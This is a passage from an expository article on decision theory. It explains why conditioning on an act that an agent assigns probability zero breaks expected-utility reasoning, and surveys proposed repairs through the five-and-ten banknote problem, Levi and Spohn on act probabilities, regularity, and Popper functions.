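# Conditioning on zero-probability actions in decision-making

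## What goes wrong when an agent is certain of its own choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. In most versions, the agent should evaluate each available act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, then adding up the results, and should take the act with the highest total. But under the usual definition of conditional probability, probabilities given an act are undefined when the act itself has probability zero. An agent that is certain what it will do gives probability zero to every other act. It therefore has no value for the alternatives, and so no reason to prefer the act it is about to take.

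### The ratio formula and expected utility

The usual definition is a ratio:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Conditional probability is defined by P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is positive. For a roll of a fair die, if A is "the number is even" and B is "the number is six", then P(A and B) is 1/6, P(A) is 1/2, and P(B|A) is 1/3. If P(A) is zero, the right-hand side is zero divided by zero, as *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) puts it. Every x then satisfies x × P(A) = P(A and B), so the equation doesn't determine P(B|A).

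An event that is possible but has probability zero is called a null event. A dart that hits a board must land at some point on it, yet the standard model gives each exact point probability zero. Some questions about null events have obvious answers. For example, given that the dart hit the exact centre, the probability that it hit the board is 1. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) criticises the ratio formula because it gives no answer in such cases, even though the conditional probability may be well defined.

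Expected utility puts conditional probabilities to work. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome (dollars will do here), and the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = sum over states S of P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Decision theorists disagree about how to read "P(S if A)". In evidential decision theory, it is the ordinary conditional probability P(S|A), so the agent considers what it would learn about the world from learning that it had taken the act. Expected utility computed this way is the conditional value of the act. In causal decision theory, the agent considers what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, but doesn't cause it to.

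The evidential and causal rules disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The evidential rule favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. The causal rule favours taking both, because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

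Causal decision theory has several formulations. In David Lewis's version, the expected utility of an act, EU(A), is the sum of P(K) × U(K and A) over hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. Another version uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs. As Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the agent finds the node that represents its act, cuts the links from that node's causes, sets the node to the act under evaluation, and works out what follows downstream.

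### Two banknotes

The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, for which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, cite a technical note by Fallenstein, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013). An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. A slightly richer variant is more useful for testing repairs. Suppose the $10 note is genuine with probability 0.9 and a worthless forgery with probability 0.1, and that the agent's choice has no bearing on which it is. Taking it would be worth $9 on average, and the $5 note is worth $5. Suppose also that the agent is certain it will take the $5 note. Its probabilities are then these:

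| | $10 note genuine | $10 note forged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $5 note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Agent takes the $10 note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional value of the $5 note gives no trouble:

V($5) = P(genuine | takes $5) × 5 + P(forged | takes $5) × 5 = (0.9/1) × 5 + (0.1/1) × 5 = 5

For the $10 note the calculation starts the same way:

V($10) = P(genuine | takes $10) × 10 + P(forged | takes $10) × 0

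It stops at the first factor:

P(genuine | takes $10) = P(genuine and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

Taking the $10 note is an *unchosen act*, meaning that it is open to the agent but the agent assigns it probability zero. If the agent had assigned it probability 0.2, the bottom row would be 0.18 and 0.02, the ratio would be 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, and the value would be $9. A probability of one in a million also gives $9. The value is undefined only when the probability is exactly zero, because the ratio is then 0/0.

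The agent's joint probabilities don't determine what taking the $10 note would be worth, even though they include a 0.9 probability that the note is genuine. Suppose a second agent believes that the dealer will swap in a forgery the moment anyone reaches for the $10 note. This agent is also certain of taking the $5 note, so it expects no swap, and its table of joint probabilities is the same as the first agent's. Yet taking the $10 note is worth $9 to the first agent and nothing to the second.

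Given that the note's condition does not depend on the act, the causal rule computes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 without dividing by the act's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidential formula has this probability in its denominator, while causal decision theory need not use it. Whether a causal theory avoids the problem depends on its formula. Brian Skyrms's version contains the term P(C | K and A), where C describes factors the act may influence, and "K and A" has probability zero whenever A does. Avoiding the problem also requires knowing the causal structure, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone knows how to draw a graph in which the act of a machine made of transistors is a single node. Anyone who prefers the evidential answer in Newcomb's problem has a further reason not to switch to causal decision theory.

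An evidential theorist can also exclude zero-probability acts from the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) include this exclusion in their statement of the evidential rule in *Functional Decision Theory*, then show how it can lead to bad choices. Their agent chooses between $1 and $100. Because it is certain it will take the $1, it leaves the $100 out of the comparison and takes the $1. Likewise, an evidential agent that starts out certain it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem takes both, even though the theory is best known for recommending only one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with the general point that a sufficiently extreme prior can make an evidential agent take any available action, regardless of what it knows about the world.

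### How an agent becomes certain

People are rarely certain of their own choices to the degree that the example requires. The difficulty belongs to self-predicting agents, whose probabilities cover their own acts as well as the rest of the world, and such an agent can reach certainty in more than one way. (Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent should have probabilities for its acts in the first place, which would block all of them.)

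The problem is clearest for a program that knows its own source code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. Only one act will happen, so an accurate enough description of the situation gives every other act probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion from a standard assumption of Bayesian theory, that an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a given program outputs on a given input is a logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its program and its input knows its act before it has done anything like choosing. No real agent can draw all those inferences, but Demski and Garrabrant do not think this removes the problem, since a real agent may still work out what it is going to do.

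An agent can also become certain of its choice through experience. Suppose it is offered the two notes every morning, has taken the $5 note all thousand times, and predicts its own choice from past frequencies. It then gives taking the $10 note a probability of 0/1000. A more careful learner might add one to each count before dividing, which gives 1/1002. The ratio formula is then defined again, but the agent has still never seen what happens when it takes the $10 note, so any conditional value it computes comes from its prior assumptions.

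An agent can also become certain of its choice at the end of deliberation. Suppose it starts out undecided, compares $9 with $5, and settles on the $10 note. It is now certain that it will take that note, so taking the $5 note has probability zero. This does no harm if the agent acts at once, but if it rechecks its reasoning first, it can no longer make the comparison that led to its decision.

Some proposals in decision theory build this step in deliberately. In Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure, an agent checks whether it would still favour an act supposing it had finally decided on it. In Ellery Eells's metatickle defence, the agent takes account of what its beliefs and desires reveal about its coming choice. Yudkowsky and Soares read both as ways of pushing the probability of taking one box in Newcomb's problem to zero. They add that a causal agent ends up with much the same beliefs,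 because if it can follow the argument for taking both boxes, it can see that it will take both, but that this does not impair its calculation.

### Why the error can last

A division by zero can make an agent choose badly without crashing the program. Suppose an agent is choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note, and is certain it will take the $5. The expected value conditional on taking the $10 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of that action, which is zero. To keep the software running, the programmer has it return 0 whenever a conditional value is undefined. The agent then compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5 note. Its prediction about itself was correct and it has observed nothing about the $10 note, so it starts the next day with the same beliefs and has no reason to correct its estimate. Any substitute value below 5 has the same effect.

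If the value filled in for the $10 note is above 5, the agent takes that note, and its certainty that it would take the $5 note turns out to be false. So an agent certain of taking the $5 note can be right only if that value is low enough. Likewise, an agent that is certain of taking the $10 note, and fills in any value below 9 for the $5 note, takes the $10 note as it expected. Both cases are consistent, and the probability calculus does not favour either.

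Demski and Garrabrant describe a general pattern in which an agent may wrongly conclude that an act would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the act, and so may never get the feedback that would have corrected the mistake. Their detailed example uses proofs instead of probabilities, with an ordinary $10 note. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10 by default. One would expect it to find no such proof.

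The problem comes from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". Suppose P were provable. A long enough search would find the proof, and the agent would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the $5 note pays 5. The second half would also be true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in classical logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

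Demski and Garrabrant call this error "stable" because more thinking does not remove it. They concede that they rigged the example a little by making the $10 the default. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first takes the $10 here. But in an environment that is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, and the problem comes back. This version involves no division, but the gap is recognisably the same, because anything follows from a false supposition, much as any number solves x × 0 = 0.

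Learning agents can have a form of this problem too. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent whose beliefs are the prices in a market where traders bet on logical and mathematical claims. One trader begins with most of the money and buys conditional contracts that make taking the $10 look worse than taking the $5, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore loses nothing and can do the same next round.

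This result shows only that some market of this kind goes wrong, given a trader who is both rich and perverse. A reply posted under the article points out that a market which gave probability 1 to everything already proven would handle this problem, but grants that the example is only an illustration and that the agents of interest face problems where no such proof is available.

Demski and Garrabrant say they do not expect future machines to fail by inferring their own actions. They point out that people take the $10 over the $5 without difficulty, even when they know they will. Someone might even hold an absurd view of the alternative ("I'd have to be blind to take the $5") and come to no harm, because that view happens to lead them to the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in the problem because nobody can yet write down what such a person is doing right.

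Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that the undefined value is the whole problem. Giving the agent some uncertainty about its acts would make the value defined, but they call this remedy unsatisfactory. Their deeper objection is that conditioning on an act also means assuming whatever would have led the agent to take it, such as a malfunction caused by a cosmic ray, even though that cause is irrelevant to what the act would achieve. If they are right, an agent can have a well-defined conditional value for taking the $10 note and still not take it.

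### Why conditional expectation does not help

A reader with some training in probability may object that mathematicians solved this long ago. The modern theory, which goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, does condition on null events, by means of conditional expectation. The trick is to condition on a whole partition of the possibilities at once. For the two notes the partition has two cells, "takes the $5" and "takes the $10", and the conditional expectation of the payoff is any function f that assigns a number to each cell so that f times the probability of the cell equals the cell's contribution to the overall average:

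f($5) × 1 = 5

f($10) × 0 = 0

The first line forces f($5) = 5. The second allows f($10) to be 9, 0, or minus a million. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, state more generally that the theory fixes conditional expectations only up to null events, so they can be changed arbitrarily on those events. A stricter notion, regular conditional probability, requires a probability distribution in every cell, including null cells. This rules out minus a million but still admits every value from $0 to $10, so it does not settle whether the unchosen act is better or worse than $5.

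Statisticians can usually tolerate this because they average over all the cells, and a null cell adds nothing to an average. But an agent comparing acts needs to know about the null cell. Kolmogorov himself held that conditional probability is inadmissible for "a given isolated hypothesis with probability zero", as quoted in Shafer and Vovk's *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018).

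One could try to approximate the null event by a shrinking series of events with positive probability. Different series can give different answers, which is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Trésor and Lukashchuk illustrate it with two independent quantities that each follow the standard bell curve and are known to be equal. Treating this information as "their difference is 0" makes 0 the most likely common value, while treating it as "their ratio is 1" makes the probability density at 0 zero.

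The method fails even earlier with the banknotes. There are only four possibilities, so a sequence of events that narrows to "takes the $10" must reach it after finitely many steps, and that event has probability zero. Trésor and Lukashchuk conclude that selecting the answer requires something from outside probability theory. They use a measure of distance between possibilities, which has to be declared along with the prior. The two banknotes come with no such measure, so a repair has to add something else and justify it.

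### Four tests for a repair

The failures so far suggest what to ask of a repair:

1. It should give a value to every available act. Striking zero-probability acts off the menu fails at once.
2. It should have grounds for the value. Choosing one version of the conditional expectation because it gives a convenient number is no better than guessing.
3. In plain cases the value should match what the act would in fact bring. For the $10 note that is $9.
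4. A wrong estimate should not be able to sustain itself by keeping the agent away from the act that would expose it.

The first test is easy to pass, and people tend to overrate passing it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that making these hypothetical values well defined doesn't guarantee that they will be reasonable. Filling every gap with 0 passes the first test and fails the other three. Filling every gap with $10, the most the note could pay, makes the agent choose the neglected note, and an agent that learns from its payoffs will then discover roughly what the note is worth. That breaks the self-confirming loop, but the $10 figure was still a guess that was off by a dollar.

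## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts

The four tests apply to ways of filling in a missing value. Some philosophers think that no value need be missing, because an agent that is still deliberating should not assign probabilities to its own acts, and so would give none of them probability zero. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this view, which Levi summed up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Other writers let the agent assign probabilities to its acts but require them all to be positive.

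In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses about an agent who is making a choice. The weak thesis is that the agent assigns none of its options probability 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Spohn and Levi hold the strong thesis. Levi limits it to the choice the agent is making now, so the agent may still predict its later choices and those of other people.

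### Spohn's and Levi's arguments

Spohn (1977) argues that probabilities for acts serve no purpose. An agent choosing between two banknotes needs to know what each would bring and how much it wants that. It then takes the one it likes most, "be its probability as it may" (quoted by Rabinowicz). We can't infer the probability of the act from the agent's choices and preferences, so Spohn sees no sense in assigning one to the act.

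He also argues from bets. Decision theorists often measure probabilities by betting rates. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, so they should also pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent a ticket that pays out if it takes the $5 note. That note is worth $4 less on average than the $10 note, so the ticket is worth buying only if its net gain is more than $4. With Rabinowicz's figures, a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 gains $5, so the agent will buy it and take the $5 note to collect. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 gains only $2, so the agent will turn it down. The price is two-thirds of the prize both times, so no probability of taking the $5 note explains both choices.

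Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, combines the bet and the act into packages. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the agent takes the $10 note, and costs p dollars. The packages are then worth:

| | With ticket | Without ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $10 note | 10 − p | 9 |
| Agent takes the $5 note | 5 − p | 5 |

At any price up to $1, no option is better than buying the ticket and taking the $10 note. The agent should therefore be willing to pay the full $1, which is a betting rate of 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent assigns probability 1 to taking the $10 note and probability zero to taking the $5 note.

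Levi adds that an act the agent is certain it will not take is not an option for it, even if taking it is within its power. Taking the $5 note is therefore not an option, and the rule "choose the best act" excludes nothing. Levi thinks a principle of choice must sometimes exclude something, so he rejects the assumption that the agent has probabilities for its acts.

For Levi, certainty requires more than probability 1. In an infinite series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet he still regards the exceptions as serious possibilities. By the same reasoning, an act with probability zero remains an option unless the agent fully believes that they will not take it.

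### How well the replies work

The betting arguments depend on treating probabilities as betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), objects that a bet can change the very event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake with worry. What he would pay for that bet doesn't measure how confident he was before anyone offered it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, likewise conclude that such interference prevents us from reading a degree of belief as a betting rate. Levi says that his argument was always conditional on equating probabilities with betting rates, so anyone who rejects that assumption can keep act probabilities.

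Rabinowicz also objects to the packages. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but she should not accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Likewise, an agent may want the ticket and the $10 note together but be unwilling to pay $1 for the ticket alone. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls the whole package and so cannot have such doubts. That is fair, but then the agent pays $1 because it can make the ticket win, so the price does not show what it expected beforehand.

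Rabinowicz does find one kind of bet that would reveal an act probability. The agent agrees to trade a ticket at a stated price without knowing whether it will be the buyer or the seller. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if the agent takes the $10 note, and the agent gives that act probability 0.3. The agent would lose $1 on average as the buyer at $4, or as the seller at $2. If it guards against the worse case, it accepts only at $3, and that price reveals the probability of 0.3. The method requires that the agent have no idea which side it will get, because otherwise the deal gives it a new motive for taking or leaving the note. Rabinowicz concedes that this condition is almost never met.

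Levi's claim about options is harder to accept. Hájek points out that a diner who is certain of choosing red wine is still able to choose white. If Levi's claim were right, an agent certain of taking the $5 note would have only one option and would make no mistake in taking it, even though it could have taken the better note. Hájek also denies that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Even an agent that is certain of this may not yet have worked out which act is rational, and until it has, it can't rule out the other acts. Levi could reply that an ideal agent knows the answer immediately, but Hájek says that such an agent does not deliberate at all. A program that can derive its own output from its source code is close to that ideal, and it still needs a value for each note.

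Spohn's argument that act probabilities have no use survives the objections about betting. Hájek replies that the evidential formula divides by the probability of the act, but this only partly answers Spohn, because the size of that probability cancels out as long as it is positive. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could use act probabilities to decide where to spend its time, since an unattractive act that it is unlikely to choose deserves little thought. That may be efficient, but an agent that wrongly thinks the $10 note worthless would then be even less likely to find its mistake.

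A better answer comes from cases in which an agent's inclination is evidence about what its act would cause. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) discusses Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. You are deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and refraining is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. It also makes them more likely to shoot, and 70% of them do, compared with 10% of people without it. You start with a 0.3 probability of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion. The surer you become that you will shoot, the surer you should be that you would miss, and once the probability of the lesion passes one half, refraining is better. The probability of the act therefore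 matters here even to a causal decision theorist, unlike in the banknote case, where the agent's choice has no bearing on whether the $10 note is genuine.

Hájek objects mainly to the gaps that Spohn and Levi require. The agent has a probability for its act before it deliberates and another afterwards, but none in between, and no evidence explains the change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it, finds new evidence at lunch, and is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not reached a new figure. The example shows that a gap can be harmless, but Marple's gap begins with new evidence, and deliberation can begin without any.

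Liu and Price therefore add a second consideration, that a question about what someone believes they will do normally turns into a question about what to do. Someone asked whether they believe it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not their own mind. In the same way, someone asked at breakfast "Do you expect to order toast today?" will normally answer by deciding whether to order it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a related contrast using the example of a person who learns that neuroscientists will use a chip in her brain to send her for a walk. She can predict the walk from that evidence, but a decision to go would rest on her reasons for walking.

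An assistant on the person's phone could still estimate the probability of toast while she decides. Liu and Price reply that the assistant is not part of the agent because it does not share responsibility for the decision, though they allow that others may use the word "agent" more broadly. In a self-predicting agent, the part that predicts and the part that chooses belong to the same program, and their argument does not rule out the predicting part assigning an act probability zero. They can say only that the choosing part should not rely on that prediction. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis in roughly those terms, as a ban on taking predictions of one's act into account. That version is easier to defend, but an evidential agent that follows it still has no probability for the act to use as the denominator in its formula.

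### Acts as inputs

Leonard Savage's decision theory does not require probabilities for acts. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes an act in Savage's framework as a function from states of nature to outcomes. Taking the $10 note is the function that yields $10 if the note is genuine and nothing if it is forged. The agent assigns probabilities only to the states, so the act is worth $9, as it is under the causal rule. The act is just a label for one row of a decision table, so an agent that is certain of taking the $5 note can still calculate the value of taking the $10 note.

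Influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to draw decision problems as graphs, also treat the act as an input, as does AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Chance nodes have probability distributions, but decision nodes don't. Where the decision affects a chance node, the analyst supplies one distribution for each possible act and then evaluates each act in turn.

This gives the right answer for the banknotes, based on the agent's beliefs about the note. But whoever sets up the decision table must supply states that do not depend on the act. In the case of the dealer who swaps in a forgery, "the note is genuine when the agent gets it" does not qualify. The table can instead use "the dealer is ready to swap", a state in which taking the $10 note yields nothing.

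An evidential agent could also do without act probabilities. Rabinowicz suggests that it might have a probability of 0.9 that the $10 note is genuine given that it takes the note, but no probability at all for taking it. He requires only that the agent's incomplete set of probabilities be extendable, in principle, to a complete and consistent one. Without a probability for the act, the 0.9 can't come from the ratio formula and needs some other basis.

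The cost is that gaps spread. If an event E is more or less likely depending on whether the agent takes act A, the probability calculus gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time about either choice. If the agent gives probability 0.3 to the million being in the closed box, its probability of taking only that box is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. An agent with no probability for its act can therefore have none for the contents of the box, or for anything else that depends on a prediction of its choice. Hájek adds the case of a twin whom you expect to choose as you do. If you had no probability for your own choice while deliberating, you could have none for the twin's choice either.

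Levi accepts this and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He also accepts that it rules out a standard assumption in game theory that all players share prior probabilities for everyone's moves, including their own. Rabinowicz thinks much of game theory would work even if players believed only that the others are rational. An agent dealing with people who predict its acts would still be unable to say how likely their predictions are.

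An agent built always to treat its acts as inputs would also lose evidence about itself. In Murder Lesion, someone who treats shooting as an input keeps the probability of the lesion at 0.3 whether or not they shoot, although 75% of those who shoot have it. Similarly, an agent that has taken the $5 note on a thousand mornings might ask what this reveals about its own reasoning. Levi can allow that question once the choices are in the past, because he thinks the same proposition can describe an act in one problem and a state in another, but an agent that always treats its acts as inputs can't ask it.

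### Requiring a positive probability

Regularity is the rule that every possible event should have positive probability. Hájek lists many philosophers and statisticians who have proposed some version of it, though he rejects it himself. If the rule is applied to acts, no possible act has probability zero, so the ratio formula can be used to condition on any of them.

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) divides an agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which chooses. The epistemic system must give positive probability to everything the decision system might do. This condition, which Hoang calls "imperfect knowledge", gives every act a value. He justifies it on the practical ground that the decision system may change slightly before it runs, even if the epistemic system has inspected it and knows its data. Such a change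 is plausible for a physical machine.

Regularity does not ensure that the agent values an act correctly. Suppose an agent gives taking the $10 note a probability of one in a million. It could assign nine-tenths of that millionth to the note being genuine and value the note at $9, or assign only one-tenth and value it at $1. Either way, its overall probability that the note is genuine can be almost exactly 0.9, because a millionth hardly affects the total. Regularity requires only that the agent give taking the note some positive probability, not that it divide that probability in any particular way.

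The conditional value of a low-probability act can mislead an agent when the act's most likely cause affects the outcome. Schwarz imagines that you will get a reward if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment if you close them intentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. If your eyes do close now, it will probably be by accident, so the conditional value of closing them is high, even though choosing to close them would bring the punishment. Schwarz's remedy is to rule out "closing your eyes" as a description of the option because it is too unspecific.

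An agent would be slow to correct such a mistake through experience. An agent that values the $10 note at $1 takes the $5 note. If it takes the $10 note by accident only once in a million mornings, it will wait about 2,700 years on average to find out what that note pays.

Hoang also proves that an agent can have positive probabilities and correct values and still expect to choose badly. In the example, the agent faces n closed boxes. A predictor who knows the agent's probabilities places a prize in the first box that the agent has a probability of 1/n or less of choosing, and leaves the others empty. With two boxes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the prize is in the second box. The agent can work this out, yet it still assigns probability 0.9 to choosing the first. If it raises its probability of choosing the second box above one half, the prize goes in the first box instead. With n boxes,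 the probability of a bad choice is always at least 1 − 1/n. The result needs a predictor who responds to the agent's uncertainty, so it does not affect a plain choice between two notes.

### How deliberation ends in certainty

Positive probabilities may also not last. Brian Skyrms (1990) models deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises the probabilities of its acts. In Joyce's presentation, the agent works out the expected utility U of each act, then averages these values using its current act probabilities. It raises the probability of any act that is better than the average and lowers the probability of any that is worse. One rule for doing this is

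new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / average U

Suppose the agent starts out evenly divided between the notes, which are worth $9 and $5. The average is $7, so the probability of taking the $10 note rises to 0.5 × 9/7, or about 0.643. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of that note by 9/5:

| Round | P(takes $10) | P(takes $5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.764 | 0.236 |
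| 5 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.999992 | 0.000008 |

The probability of taking the $5 note is above zero after any finite number of rounds, but its limit is zero. An agent that satisfies regularity at every step will therefore assign probability zero to the act it doesn't choose if it carries the process through to the limit.

Joyce requires that the agent never lower a worse act's probability to zero in a single step, because that would remove the act from further consideration. The updating rule here multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. An agent that begins certain of taking the $5 note therefore stays certain. If an agent begins with a one-in-a-million probability of taking the $10 note and correctly values that note at $9, it will favour the note after 24 rounds. If it values the note at $1, the same rule lowers the probability further.

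In this model, act probabilities are a large part of deliberation, which looks like a direct answer to Spohn. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the disagreement is mostly about words. Joyce says an agent has beliefs about its coming act, which they would call partly formed intentions. They also point out that Joyce agrees with Levi on the central point, since he holds that an agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce regards "I am likely to do this, so I should" as a fallacy. In Murder Lesion, however, the agent does need to consider how likely it is to shoot, because this is evidence about whether it would miss.

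Deliberation in Murder Lesion also stops short of certainty. Shooting starts out better, so its probability rises, but that makes the lesion more likely and shooting less attractive. Deliberation settles when the probability of the lesion is one half and both acts are worth 0. The probability of shooting is then 0.6 if the agent holds fixed what shooting indicates about the lesion, and 0.4 if the agent holds fixed how strongly the lesion influences people to shoot. Joyce leans towards 0.4 but says he has no principled argument for it. On either figure, both acts keep a positive probability, so the ratio formula works. The banknote case has no such balance point, because becoming surer of taking the $10 note doesn't lower the value of taking it.

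## Popper functions and primitive conditional probability

Once an agent is certain which of the two banknotes it will choose, its unconditional probabilities no longer yield a value for the other note. Several theories of probability avoid this by starting from the probability of one thing given another and treating unconditional probability as a special case. Philosophers usually call the functions in these theories Popper functions, after Karl Popper.

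### Reversing the definition

This approach treats conditional probability as primitive, meaning that it isn't defined in terms of anything else. P(A) is then short for P(A|T), where T is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't".

Hájek argued for this reversal in 2003. One of his examples comes from quantum mechanics, which gives a probability of 1/2 that a certain particle turns out "spin-up" given that a physicist measures its spin in a certain direction. The theory gives no probability that the physicist will decide to make the measurement, so the ratio formula has no denominator. But laboratory statistics agree very well with 1/2, and Hájek thinks it would be perverse to call the conditional probability undefined.

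An agent's own choices are a similar case. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington, who finds it absurd that someone deliberating must work out how likely they are to do something before judging what would follow from it. If conditional probability is primitive, Rabinowicz's agent can be 90% confident that the $10 note is genuine given that it takes the note, without assigning a probability to taking it.

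Not everyone accepts the whole argument. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, suggests that the acts in a decision problem may be part of the background against which an agent assigns probabilities rather than conditions in the ordinary sense, which is close to treating acts as inputs. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, rejects the common claim that we must take conditional probability as basic because every probability depends on background information. He points out that "everyone is here" also depends on which people the speaker means, yet logicians don't write that into every formula. He does accept the more modest reason that the ratio formula can't handle conditions that are possible but have probability zero. That reason is enough to justify taking conditional probability as basic when valuing unchosen acts.

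### The axioms

Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give four axioms, which in plainer notation are:

1. P(A|A) = 1.
2. For any condition C, the probabilities given C either obey the ordinary rules of probability or all equal 1.
3. P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).
4. If P(A|B) = 1 and P(B|A) = 1, then conditioning on A gives the same results as conditioning on B.

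The multiplication rule (axiom 3) is the most important. Suppose we roll a fair die, and let C be "at least four", B "even" and A "six". Given C, the chance of an even number is 2/3. Given an even number that is at least four, the chance of a six is 1/2. The product is 1/3, which is the chance of a six given C.

If C is a tautology, the rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B). When P(B) is positive, dividing by it gives the ratio formula, so a Popper function agrees with that formula wherever the formula is defined. This equation does not determine P(A|B) when P(B) is zero.

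Bas van Fraassen called a condition "abnormal" if everything has probability 1 given it, and "normal" otherwise. A contradiction is always abnormal. Possible events can be abnormal too, but only if they have probability zero given every normal condition. To see why, suppose B is abnormal and C is normal. Since "B and not-B" is impossible, the multiplication rule gives

0 = P(not-B and B|C) = P(not-B|B and C) × P(B|C)

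Anything that entails an abnormal event is also abnormal, so "B and C" is abnormal and the first factor on the right is 1. P(B|C) must therefore be zero.

An agent can't value an abnormal act. If taking the $10 note were abnormal, "genuine" and "forged" would each have probability 1 given that act, and the usual expected-value sum would be 1 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 10. But if we split "genuine" into "genuine and it is raining" and "genuine and it is dry", each would also have probability 1, and the sum would rise to 20.

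The axioms don't rule this out. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, use two-place probabilities in a logic of what agents ought to do given their beliefs. They note that the ratio formula satisfies the axioms if we set the conditional probability to 1 whenever the denominator is zero. An agent that did so would have a Popper function but no usable value for any unchosen act. Passing the first test therefore also requires every available act to be normal.

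### Popper, Rényi and the game theorists

Makinson compares several systems by how they treat events that are possible but have probability zero:

| System | Possible events with probability zero |
|---|---|
| Popper | Each may be normal or abnormal |
| Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum | All are normal |
| Rudolf Carnap | There are none |
| Ratio formula with 1 filled in | All are abnormal |

Only the first two help with unchosen acts, and only Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's guarantees that every possible act is normal. Carnap's is a form of regularity, and Makinson shows that conditioning on an uncertain event violates it, because the event's negation then has probability zero but is still logically possible.

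Alfréd Rényi avoided abnormal conditions by specifying which events can serve as conditions and leaving probabilities given anything else undefined. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, states essentially Rényi's axioms:

- Every listed condition has probability 1 given itself.
- Given any listed condition, the probabilities of incompatible events add up.
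- If V entails X and X entails U, then P(V|U) = P(V|X) × P(X|U), where X and U are listed conditions.

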